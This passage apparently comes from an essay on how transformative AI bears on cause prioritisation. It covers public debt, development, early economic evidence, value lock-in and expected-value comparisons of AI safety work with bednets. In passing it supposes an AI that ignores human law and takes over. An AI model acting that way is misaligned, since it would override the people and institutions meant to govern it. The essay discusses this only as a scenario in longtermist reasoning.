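| Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 1 point | 35% | 94 points |

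Only the last row would leave the debt smaller than it is today. The third row has the same growth but half the benefit, because the government taxes income from capital less than income from work. Changing that would take a political decision, and the people AI has made richer would pay more.

Political choices matter even when everyone gains. Of the 39 points in the first row, 30 come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Under current law, for example, pensions rise only with prices once people retire, so retirees' incomes would fall further behind workers' incomes over time. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this, because tax revenue and most kinds of federal spending have shown no trend relative to GDP for decades. This supports the reader who told Kling in 2005 that government could grow as fast as the economy.

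An AI boom could also bring new costs. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But longer lives, lost jobs, a shift of income towards capital, higher interest rates and an AI arms race could together cancel more than half of that improvement. The effect of longer lives complicates Amodei's expectation that better health will rescue Social Security and Medicare. Better health helps those budgets if people also work longer, but it could ruin them if people live to 150 and still retire at 67.

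Economists at Yale were only a little more hopeful. In their model, fast productivity growth without mass unemployment would stop the debt from rising relative to the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that keeping it at its present level would also require holding federal spending steady.

All these estimates assume far less growth than transformative AI would bring. Suppose the government borrows 6% of GDP every year, including what it needs to pay interest. Its debt eventually settles at about 156% of GDP if the economy grows by 4% a year in money terms, but at about 36% if the economy grows by 20%. Growth that fast could fix the debt without any restraint from politicians, as long as interest rates don't rise so much that the government has to borrow more. Rates probably would rise, but nobody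 has experience of an advanced economy growing that fast.

### What holds poorer countries back

Much of the good that people hope for from AI would have to happen in poor countries. In Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), another team at the organisation considers three explanations of why countries stay poor, and thinks AI would help most with the first:

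- Geography. Tropical countries suffer from disease, heat and poor soils. AI could speed up work on neglected tropical diseases, which cause roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. It could also improve crops and weather forecasts.
- Institutions. AI may help an honest government to collect taxes. But it also makes surveillance cheaper, so a dictator can stay in power without delivering growth, and demand for minerals such as cobalt could enrich corrupt elites.
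- Trade. Countries have most reliably become rich by moving workers from farms into factories, which went there for the low wages. If robots make goods just as cheaply in rich countries, companies lose that reason to move.

The team suspects that geography is not the main obstacle in many countries. Mobile phones illustrate the difference between helping people and making a country rich. Amodei notes that they spread quickly through Africa without charity, which is a fair reason to expect other useful technology to spread. Rethink Priorities adds that mobile money in East Africa reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but that the evidence that it raised productivity is much weaker.

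Amodei also thinks AI advisers might match or beat the planners behind East Asia's boom. Rethink Priorities replies that South Korea and Taiwan depended on officials who worked closely with companies without being controlled by them, and that this trust took decades to build. An AI could presumably give good advice on the first day, but a government that profits from bad policy has no reason to take it. The team doesn't focus on superintelligence, though, so its doubts apply best to the early part of the transition.

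Jenny Kudymowa, in *What does AI progress mean for health systems*, similarly finds that over the next two to five years AI will help most where clinics lack information or coordination, and least where they lack staff, buildings or money. It can also move a bottleneck. If an AI tool finds twice as many people with tuberculosis but the clinic has drugs for only half of them, the rest wait for treatment instead of diagnosis. She thinks obstacles such as poor data and unreliable infrastructure often matter more than the quality of the AI.

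### What AI had changed by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had achieved much more in research than in most people's daily lives. It had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and proving unsolved theorems is an ability Amodei had in mind when he described powerful AI. Its effects on the economy were much harder to find.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate how the US economy would have looked without the boom in data centres. The country was spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment. Because companies imported most of the equipment, this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures leave out anything people gain by using AI at work. Furman thinks those gains have begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

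*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also concludes that AI use was growing fast but most firms used it lightly or not at all, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had older causes. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) gives a more hopeful reading, in which productivity follows a J-curve: companies first spend time and money reorganising for little gain, and the benefits come later. Electricity followed a similar path. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that owners had arranged their factories around one large engine, and that electric motors made a better arrangement possible only if the owners were willing to redesign the building.

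AI has brought a real benefit in breast cancer screening, though such benefits can take a long time to prove. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that compared radiologists assisted by AI with the usual pair of radiologists working without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been chance.

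A trial of AI-supported mammography screening enrolled 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The main results came out in January 2026, mostly because the researchers had to wait for any missed cancers to appear. A much better system tested in the same way would need the same wait, and hospitals would still have to decide whether to buy it.

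We can therefore expect stronger AI to speed up invention well before it speeds up everything else, and problems that depend on long trials or political agreement to be among the last solved. The small effect on GDP is much weaker evidence about how fast stronger systems would spread. Today a firm often has to reorganise its work around a tool that does only part of a job. An AI that could do the whole job might need less reorganisation, and could plan much of it. Many of the most impressive results were also only weeks or months old. Electric motors had little effect on factories in their first few years, but much larger effects followed.

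### If AI solves only part of a problem

AI could change priorities without solving any problem completely. A commenter on the Worldview Investigation Team's piece suggested that transformative AI might remove 50-90% of the value of other work, and that shifting a lot of money towards AI could make sense even if a project kept 30% of its value. The team agreed that AI could substantially reduce the value of many projects. But it didn't want to replace one general rule with another, because AI might also make some problems worse or make today's decisions more important.

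The commenter is right that priorities can change long before other work becomes useless. If two projects do equal good per dollar, even a small discount on one means the next dollar should go to the other. But, as with slow projects, a project that does sufficiently more good per dollar than the alternative can remain the better choice even after a large discount. The alternative may need a discount too, since research on today's AI systems can go out of date quickly.

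A partial solution can also make the remaining work more valuable. If a remedy needs four steps, including invention and adoption, and each has a 50% chance of success, a campaign that raises the chance of adoption to 60% adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of overall success. If AI makes invention certain, the same campaign adds 2.5 points. A charity that searches for malaria drugs might then have little left to do, while one that trains health workers to deliver them could do twice as much good. Reducing the estimated value of all malaria work by the same proportion to account for AI would therefore misjudge both charities.

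Another commenter worried that people would use this kind of reasoning to justify small adjustments to whatever they were already doing. This is a real danger, because a malaria charity can move money from laboratories to clinics much more easily than it can ask whether its donors could do more good on a different problem. It can't answer that question with the calculation about the four steps.

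## Does everything we do now affect the future only through AI?

A malaria charity that asks whether its donors could do more good elsewhere will soon hear that only work on AI can affect the world of 2100. This answer depends on a seldom stated premise that what we do now will affect the world after the transition to transformative AI only if it changes how that transition goes. The premise is broader than the claim that AI will cure malaria, because it is supposed to hold whether the transition goes well or badly.

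### The bottleneck argument

Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team found this premise behind all three of the arguments it examined, that AI will solve our problems, kill us or upset our plans. It reconstructed what they have in common:

1. The value of the future passes through the AI transition as through a bottleneck, and work on other problems has no significant effect that bypasses it.
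2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to make the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety research, makes the transition go well.

It follows that only direct work on AI is effective. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of its premises.

The claim that everything we do now affects the future only through AI is most plausible if the transition is a single event that ends in either utopia or extinction. The team instead expects many changes spread over years and countries, which would give other work more time to have effects of its own.

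The team cites Bertrand Russell as a warning. In *The Future of Mankind*, an essay from about 1950, Russell predicted that before the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would rule the world with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of these had happened by 2021, when the website UnHerd asked why he had been wrong. Even in war and diplomacy, which nuclear weapons changed most, conventional arms and older forms of statecraft still mattered.

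Russell's mistake is only weak evidence about AI. If human life had ended, nobody would be here to record that he was right. Advanced AI might also be able to run a government or a laboratory, which nuclear weapons can't. The industrial revolution is a better comparison because it transformed society. Countries, religions and political movements survived it, and early campaigners against slavery influenced the industrial world without having to change the course of industrialisation. Less might survive a larger upheaval, but the bottleneck argument holds only if almost nothing does.

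Even if the bottleneck is real, some benefits don't depend on getting through it. A child who avoids malaria in 2027 has a healthier childhood whether the world of 2050 is good, bad or empty. The team's own example is a project that would spare chickens millions of hours of suffering over the next year, which nothing AI does ten years from now can undo. These benefits may not affect the far future, but they keep their full value. AI can take away only later benefits, such as the child's adult life if everyone dies in 2045.

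A defender of the argument can reply that the far future is so large that a few good years hardly matter by comparison. But the defender is then claiming that AI work outweighs other work, which requires an estimate of what AI work achieves. The team points out that even if other work were useless, AI work might be useless too, and that some safety research may bring dangerous systems sooner.

The claim that only direct work on AI helps also depends on what counts as "direct". People who want future AI to care about animals may need to get facts about animals into its training data and persuade the people who control it. If that counts as direct work, the claim is compatible with a good deal of ordinary animal advocacy. Otherwise the claim is false, because such advocacy could improve the transition to transformative AI. Other ordinary problems, such as war and disease, may also affect the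 transition.

### How long an effect lasts

An effect can bypass the bottleneck only if it survives the transition without having changed it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how long effects survive. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the very long run, and Tarsney asks whether this view holds up given that we can't predict that far ahead.

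He considers attempts to put the world into a lasting better state when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. The better state has to be much better, we have to be able to make it more likely, and both states have to be durable. The worse state has to be durable because a law that stands for a thousand years achieves little in the long run if parliament would have passed the same law two years later.

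Tarsney calls anything that ends the difference an exogenous nullifying event. A negative one puts the world into the worse state whatever we did, and a positive one puts it into the better state whatever we did. In the simpler of his two models, humanity stays on Earth and the expected value of an attempt is:

EV = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the attempt raises the probability that the better state exists at the start, v is how much better that state is per year, r is the expected number of nullifying events per year, and T is the date when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no nullifying event has happened by year t, so r works like the yearly probability of the transition in the earlier calculations. If T is very distant, the value is about p × v / r, and halving r doubles it. In Tarsney's other model, humanity spreads to the stars and the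 amount at stake grows with the cube of time, so a tenfold fall in r can raise the value about ten-thousandfold.

Almost everything therefore depends on r, which Tarsney calls the hardest number to estimate. He is fairly confident that r is below 1% a year for attempts to prevent human extinction, and it could be close to zero. He suspects that r is higher for reforms of institutions or values, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. This is discouraging for most work on ordinary problems.

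His model starts a thousand years from now, so it needs some adapting before we can apply it to AI. Suppose a country bans cages for hens this year. Each year there is a 2% chance that the ban stops making a difference, either because a government repeals it or because the country would have banned cages by then anyway. The transition comes in 15 years and may end any difference the ban still makes. If it doesn't, the ban could still stop making a difference later, perhaps with a different yearly chance. With these invented numbers, the expected time that the ban makes a difference before the transition is about 13 years. The table shows how many more years to expect afterwards.

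| Chance that the transition wipes out the difference | Later rate of 2% a year | Later rate of 0.01% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 19 years | 3,700 years |
| 99% | 0.4 years | 74 years |

The hidden premise, that what we do now affects the future only through AI, is close to true if the transition will almost certainly erase any other difference we make and the world afterwards is as changeable as ours. But if the world becomes very stable, even a 1% chance that a difference survives the transition is worth more than all the good it does beforehand. This is a problem for the bottleneck argument, since many people think the transition is so important precisely because they expect its results to be permanent.

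### When AI would make present conditions permanent

The transition would nullify the hen ban if an AI that ignored human law took over, or if cheap egg substitutes ended the caging of hens worldwide. The transition would make the ban permanent if the government handed enforcement of its existing laws to AI systems that no later government could change. The ban might also affect the transition itself, for example if AI developers took their ideas about animals from the country's laws. The transition would then not be exogenous in Tarsney's sense, which requires it to be independent of our choices.

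The philosopher William MacAskill thinks there is a serious possibility that what we do now will have permanent effects. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to transformative AI, he answers the objection that only extinction has effects that last in the long run. He admits that human affairs have always been in flux, but compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, can't choose the next generation's values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced technology could remove all of these limits. New inventions might also eventually stop upsetting the political order, because few would be left to make.

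MacAskill also doubts that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. With even odds on both, the chance that the region stays empty is only one in four, so Tarsney's positive nullifying events could also reduce the value of preventing extinction.

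He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) in how good the future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, not a calculation. It leaves two thirds of the uncertainty for later centuries, which counts against the idea that everything depends on the AI transition.

### Values built into AI systems

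An AI could make values last by enforcing them. The Forethought essay describes a hypothetical dominant government that wants to make its constitution permanent. The government trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, puts it in charge of the police and the army, and stores copies in several places. As newer versions learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they haven't drifted from it. People could also preserve their values by living indefinitely or by designing descendants who share them. If Stalin could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself, nothing inside his regime might have brought it to an end.

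The effects of today's work on public attitudes would last in this way only if developers can give an AI stable values, the people who choose those values are influenced by public attitudes and not just their own, and the values bear on the questions that come up later. Views on many current political disputes probably don't meet the last condition. An AI that preserved today's majority view on immigration would still have to decide whether AIs have rights, which most people have hardly thought about. A change in something more basic, such as whether people care about suffering in creatures unlike themselves, seems more likely to affect such decisions.

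Even then, the wrong values may lock in. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, agree that values could lock in, but doubt that concern for the long-term future would be one of them while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. The same partiality would make concern for distant poor people or farm animals less likely to lock in. Advocates for these causes therefore have more to gain if they succeed before any lock-in, but partiality makes their success less likely.

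### Ownership of capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation will probably make inequality grow without limit, until the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. They think he was probably wrong about the past, because workers have gained from the accumulation of capital. When there are more hammers than people to use them, hammers lose value and workers become more valuable. If machines could do the hammering too, this limit on inequality would disappear.

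Present ownership would matter this much only if machines replaced nearly all workers, property rights survived the transition, and governments did not tax away most of the gains. According to the essay, a progressive tax on capital would have to be global to work. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) adds that the argument involves how fast equipment wears out and how much returns differ between investors.

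Even if all this turns out in investors' favor, the ranking of owners by wealth may change. Suppose one family's fortune grows by 5% a year. Another family starts with a tenth as much but saves more, so its fortune grows by 8% a year. The poorer family overtakes the richer one after about 82 years. A family with no capital and no wages has nothing to save and can never catch up. A policy that gave every child a share in a national investment fund might therefore have a more lasting effect than one that raised wages, as long as no later government cancelled the shares.

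MacAskill suggests one way the ranking could become permanent. If star systems are auctioned off and are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever is richest at the time could buy them and keep them indefinitely. He thinks space settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to accelerate technology.

### Political institutions

The American founders may turn out to be the best counterexample to the premise that what we do now affects the future only through AI. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form and gained power for about 250 years. Forethought argues that if the United States leads in superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on the same ideals, the founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have liked, without knowing anything about AI.

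But we know which constitution to pick only because it lasted. France adopted one in 1791 that lasted about a year, and a supporter of liberty at the time could hardly have known which of the two would matter in 2026. For one of today's institutions to survive, its country has to keep a share of world power through the transition. That could be harder for democracies if autocracies grow faster once AI does the work, a possibility Trammell discusses in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*. The institution also has to survive when rulers may no longer need their citizens as workers or soldiers, and whoever designs the later system has to want to keep it.

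A government might not need to secure its position for ever at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are safe for ten years use that time to make themselves safe for another twenty, then forty, and so on. If they have a 10% chance of failing at each stage (again an invented number), they have a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which take more than 10,000 years, but they will fall eventually. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, they have about an 81% chance of never falling. To last for ever, a regime therefore has to keep reducing its chance of failure from one stage to the next, but a regime that doesn't could still last longer than recorded history.

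Autocrats could do this as easily as democratic leaders, so keeping a would-be autocrat out of office just before the transition could be one of the most lasting achievements of ordinary political work.

### What anyone could do about it

MacAskill's essay belongs to Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series about improving the futures in which humanity survives rather than making survival more likely. A later essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, acknowledges that the case for this work "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are. The series proposes preventing autocracy after AI reaches human level, governing the settlement of space, making some commitments explicitly temporary and slowing the intelligence explosion.

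These proposals go well beyond safety research, but they are all about the transition or its aftermath. They give little reason to hope that work on fertility or public debt will have lasting effects of its own. An AI's constitution is unlikely to preserve the debt ratio or birth rate of 2035. These problems are more likely to have lasting effects by changing who is in power when the AI arrives and how well prepared they are.

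## How can a small change in the odds outweigh a large direct benefit?

Suppose one programme saves 10,000 people from malaria, and another leaves the government slightly better prepared for transformative AI. The second may save nobody directly, and nobody can ever measure how much it improved the odds of a good outcome. People who think AI outweighs everything else and people who defend work on ordinary problems can use the same formula to compare the two programmes, but they disagree about what to put into it.

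### The formula

In the simplest case the transition has only two possible results, a good outcome worth G and a bad one worth B. If the good outcome has probability P, the expected value of the future is P × G + (1 − P) × B. An action that raises P by a small amount, ΔP, adds ΔP × G and takes away ΔP × B. If the action also has a direct benefit D, its total value is:

D + ΔP × (G − B)

The stake, G − B, is the amount that depends on how the transition goes. An action with no direct benefit does as much good as saving 10,000 lives when ΔP times the stake equals 10,000 lives. If the bad outcome is extinction and only the 8 billion people alive today count, the break-even ΔP is 10,000 divided by 8 billion, or 1.25 in a million. If 10^16 future lives count, the break-even ΔP is one in a trillion.

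| Lives at stake | Change in the odds worth 10,000 lives |
| --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a million |
| 10^14 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10^16 | 1 in a trillion |
| 10^24 | 1 in 100 billion billion |

Two fairly ordinary 1-in-1,000 chances can combine to change the odds by one in a million. Suppose a training scheme has a 1-in-1,000 chance of putting a competent official in the right job during the transition, and that official has a 1-in-1,000 chance of turning a bad outcome into a good one. The scheme is then worth 8,000 lives if we count only people alive today, and 10 billion if we count 10^16 future lives.

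The bad outcome could be a dictatorship rather than extinction. If people live half as well under it, the stake is half of G. If most lives under it are worse than no life at all, B is negative and the stake is larger than G.

The formula treats a future life as equal to a present one. It also gives a one-in-a-trillion change its full weight, which many people think is unreasonable.

### The case for targeted work

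The figure of 10^16 comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and a billion people at a time live on it for about a century each, there will be 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out the possibility that people will settle other planets or that conscious beings will exist as software.

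In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare several kinds of targeted work with bednets. They think any reasonable estimate of the number of future beings is at least 10^24, but they also try 10^18 and 10^14. For the lowest figure, they assume that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives a century, and give no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

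"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes that bed nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For AI, it assumes at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and guesses that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, so each $100 would lower it by at least one in a trillion. If we use Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a $100 donation would do at least as much good, in expectation, as saving 10,000 people.

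The next table gives their estimates of the lives, or the equivalent, that $100 saves.

| $100 spent on | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| NASA's search for large asteroids, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Health systems, to prevent pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Bednets, near-term effect only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

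In the last column, spending on pandemics does slightly less good than spending on nets, the asteroid search does only twice as much, and AI work still does 4,000 times as much. But the asteroid figure is based on decades of astronomy, while Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure.

A small change in the odds may outweigh the direct benefit even without counting future people. If $100 of AI work lowers extinction risk by one in a trillion, it saves 0.008 of the 8 billion lives today, about a third as many as $100 of bed nets. But that estimate assumes a deliberately low 0.1% risk from AI. The median answer in a survey of AI researchers that the paper cites was 5%, and at that level the same $100 saves 0.4 lives, or 16 times as many as nets. People who are worried enough about AI can therefore put it first for the sake of people alive today,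 provided that money reduces the risk as efficiently as Greaves and MacAskill guess.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a model of growth and extinction risk. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would spend heavily to make advanced AI safer, even if catastrophe were unlikely. If no amount of money could remove the risk, the planner would often prefer not to build the AI. That preference can change if people's wellbeing keeps rising with wealth without limit, because a rich enough future could then make up for the danger.

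The guess about what $1 billion would achieve may be out of date. Greaves and MacAskill were writing when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. The host of Into AI Safety put spending on AI safety at about $180 million in 2024, and later money usually achieves less because the best projects get funded first. But the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that only a few thousand people work on the most important of these problems, so some good projects probably still lack funding.

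The bednet figure in this comparison also covers only near-term effects. Greaves and MacAskill say their paper doesn't rule out that nets are the best way to improve the far future too. They think this unlikely, because it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best way to save lives now were also the best way to help people a million years away. But the long-run effects of nets could still matter even if other options improve the far future more.

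### The same formula for ordinary problems

In *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness*, Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, argues for counting these effects because every action influences the far future to some extent. A health charity also trains staff, develops methods, and gets donors interested in distant strangers, and some of those people go on to do other things. Tomasik was replying to claims that influencing the far future matters 10^30 times as much as solving today's problems. Those claims assume that only a few actions affect the far future, by influencing superintelligence or the settlement of space. But for the health charity's effect on the future to be 10^30 times smaller than another charity's, all its indirect influences would have to cancel out almost perfectly.

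Suppose a donor has $1 million and 10^16 lives are at stake. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, spending the money on AI work improves the odds by one in 100 million, which is worth 100 million lives. Spending it on nets saves 250 people directly, so AI work looks 400,000 times better. Now suppose that nets also improve the odds, but only by a thousandth as much (an invented figure). That adds 100,000 lives to the 250, making AI work only about 1,000 times better.

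Raising the stake to 10^24 lives multiplies both projects' indirect effects equally, so it doesn't widen the relative gap between them. Once the stake is so large that the direct benefits are negligible by comparison, the ratio between the two projects' value is the ratio between their effects on the odds. An enormous future therefore can't make AI work 10^30 times more important than another project unless AI work improves the odds 10^30 times as much.

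Both the small-shift argument and the outweighing argument hold in this example. Nets are far from negligible, since they are worth about 400 times what their direct benefit suggests, but AI work is better still. To overturn the second conclusion, a defender of nets would have to show that nets improve the odds about as much as AI work does, not just that they improve them.

Tomasik thinks the gap is usually much smaller than 1,000 times. He suspects many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, partly because a charity that is outstanding in one way is rarely as outstanding in every other way. In his illustration, charity A scores 1,000 on its main aim and charity B scores 1. On three side effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, while B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A's advantage falls from 1,000 times to about 147 times. He also points out that people move between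 causes. If 5% of the people who join one cause later move to a second, recruiting for the first is worth about 5% as much as recruiting for the second, even if the first achieves nothing.

*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) replied that indirect effects may multiply direct ones instead of adding to them. If a programme saves D lives and each survivor has an effect F on the future, its total effect is D × F. As long as D and F are independent, a charity that saves 1,000 times as many people also has 1,000 times the expected total effect. Multiplying seems right for some indirect effects and adding for others. The total effect of what survivors go on to do should grow with the number of survivors, but the effect of a charity's example on other charities doesn't have to.

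The effect of safety research on the transition could also be far more than 100 times that of nets, yet far less than 10^30 times. A ratio of 10^30 would require the positive and negative effects of nets on the transition to cancel almost exactly, which is implausible. But the effect of nets could easily be a million times smaller than that of safety research, since most people who receive nets have no contact with anyone who builds or governs AI. In the example, the $1 million spent on nets would then save only 100 lives through its effect on the transition, in addition to the 250 it saves directly.

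Eight years later, Tomasik still thought the essay basically correct, but conceded that his argument is more plausible if many parts of society shape the future. If a small group will have far more influence than everyone else, and we can tell in advance who they are, charities may differ more in effectiveness. So the small-shift argument is stronger if voters, courts, armies and many governments all influence the transition than if a few companies decide how it goes.

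He expects many charities picked at random to do harm on balance. Homeopaths Without Borders gives out medicine that does nothing, but it can still do harm by drawing donations away from better charities. If 5% of its donors would otherwise have given to Oxfam, a donation to it might do about 5% as much harm as the same donation to Oxfam does good. ΔP can also be negative. With 10^16 lives at stake, a programme that saves 10,000 people but worsens the odds by two in a trillion does more harm than good.

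People can also easily confuse the effect of a problem with the effect of a programme to reduce it. Suppose the public debt lowers the chance of a good outcome by a tenth of a percentage point, which would make it a very important problem. A reform that removes a thousandth of the debt might then improve the odds by only one in a million. That is still an enormous benefit if 10^16 lives are at stake, but anyone deciding whether to support the reform needs to know the effect of the reform, not the effect of the whole debt.

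### Ranking problems by their effect on the odds

The small-shift argument implies that ordinary problems aren't negligible, but it also changes which of them matter most. Suppose one charity saves 10,000 people from a painful disease and has no effect on the transition to transformative AI. Another relieves nobody's suffering but makes government statistics more accurate, which improves the odds of a good transition by one in 100 billion. If 10^16 lives are at stake, that improvement is worth 100,000 lives in expectation, ten times the number of people the first charity saves.

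Someone who uses the argument to defend malaria work therefore agrees to judge that work mainly by its effect on the transition. By that standard, a problem that hurts almost nobody today, such as a shortage of officials who understand computers, may matter more than malaria, however many people malaria kills.

One of Tomasik's own examples shows that this reasoning can lead to uncomfortable conclusions. A health charity in a poor country may save more than 100 times as many lives per dollar as one in a rich country. But he argues that the gap in their total effects is smaller, because people in rich countries contribute more to the world economy, export more of their culture, and will probably do most to shape advanced AI. By this reasoning, saving an engineer in California could be worth more than saving several children in Malawi. Tomasik still favours charities in poor countries, partly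 because supporting them teaches people to care about strangers. But if that indirect effect turned out to be small, saving the engineer could be worth more under the formula.

People who find this unacceptable can give future lives less weight or say that we owe more to the worst off. Either view would make suffering count for more, but it would also weaken the argument that ordinary problems matter because of the AI transition.

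It isn't clear how many choices should be ranked this way. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments for longtermism cover only a small set of risks and choices. They reach no firm conclusion about whether the rest should also be decided by their effects on the far future. By the same formula, if an ordinary programme saves 10,000 lives and changes the odds by much less than one in a trillion, its direct benefit is still most of its value, even with 10^16 lives at stake. We can go on judging such a programme by the suffering it relieves.

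### If later dangers persist

All these figures assume that humanity can expect a very long future once the transition has gone well. David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*. He observes that people who think the risk of existential catastrophe this century is very high usually take that as a reason to spend more on reducing it. But if the risk stays high in later centuries, surviving this one gains us much less, because something else will probably destroy us soon afterwards.

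In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and adding up the value of each century that humanity may survive gives:

v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth almost 1,000.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If humanity survives the century, it gets the value of that century plus an expected four more, so the gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. Suppose instead that the risk is 2% per century and we cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 1.8%. Survival is then worth 50 centuries, but its probability rises by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. Eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth exactly one century, whatever the level of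 risk.

At 10 billion lives a century, a persistent 20% risk reduces the number of lives at stake from 10^16 to 50 billion. Matching the benefit of saving 10,000 lives would then take a one in 5 million change in the odds, up from one in a trillion. The table shows how this affects the $1 million example.

| Lives at stake | Nets, direct benefit | Nets, through the odds | AI work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
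| 10^16 | 250 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 50 billion | 250 | 0.5 | 500 |

AI work goes from being about 1,000 times as valuable as nets to twice as valuable, and the argument that nets matter because they slightly shift the odds almost disappears. Nearly all the value of nets now comes from the lives they save directly, so it is again right to rank ordinary problems by how much suffering they cause.

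This is a little unfair to AI work, because it combines a very high risk in every century with Greaves and MacAskill's very low risk from AI. If AI causes half of the 20% risk, the risk from AI is 100 times higher than they assumed, and preventing 1% of it does 100 times as much good. Spending the $1 million on AI work then saves the equivalent of 50,000 lives. If nets still change the odds by a thousandth as much, that effect is worth 50 lives, a fifth of their direct benefit. Persistent risk therefore weakens the small-shift argument much more than it weakens the case for AI work.

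Thorstad tests several assumptions that would make reducing risk more valuable. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the hundredth is worth 100 times as much as the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. Even a programme that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only about 0.56 of a century. Very fast growth can make cutting risk enormously valuable, but mainly if the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20%, and about 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

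### If the danger passes

The best reply to Thorstad is what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk may be high now and fall later. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth only 2.8 centuries, because humanity will probably not reach the safe period even with the cut.

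Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should do almost anything to survive it. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety. Some people hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by learning to act as one. But some countries contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would protect at most twenty times as many people as they do. That might make it care twenty times as much about existential risk, which is far less than the hypothesis needs. An economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that societies will spend a growing share of their money on safety as they get richer. Thorstad replies that the model treats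 consumption as the source of the danger, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology, and that safety research can create new dangers.

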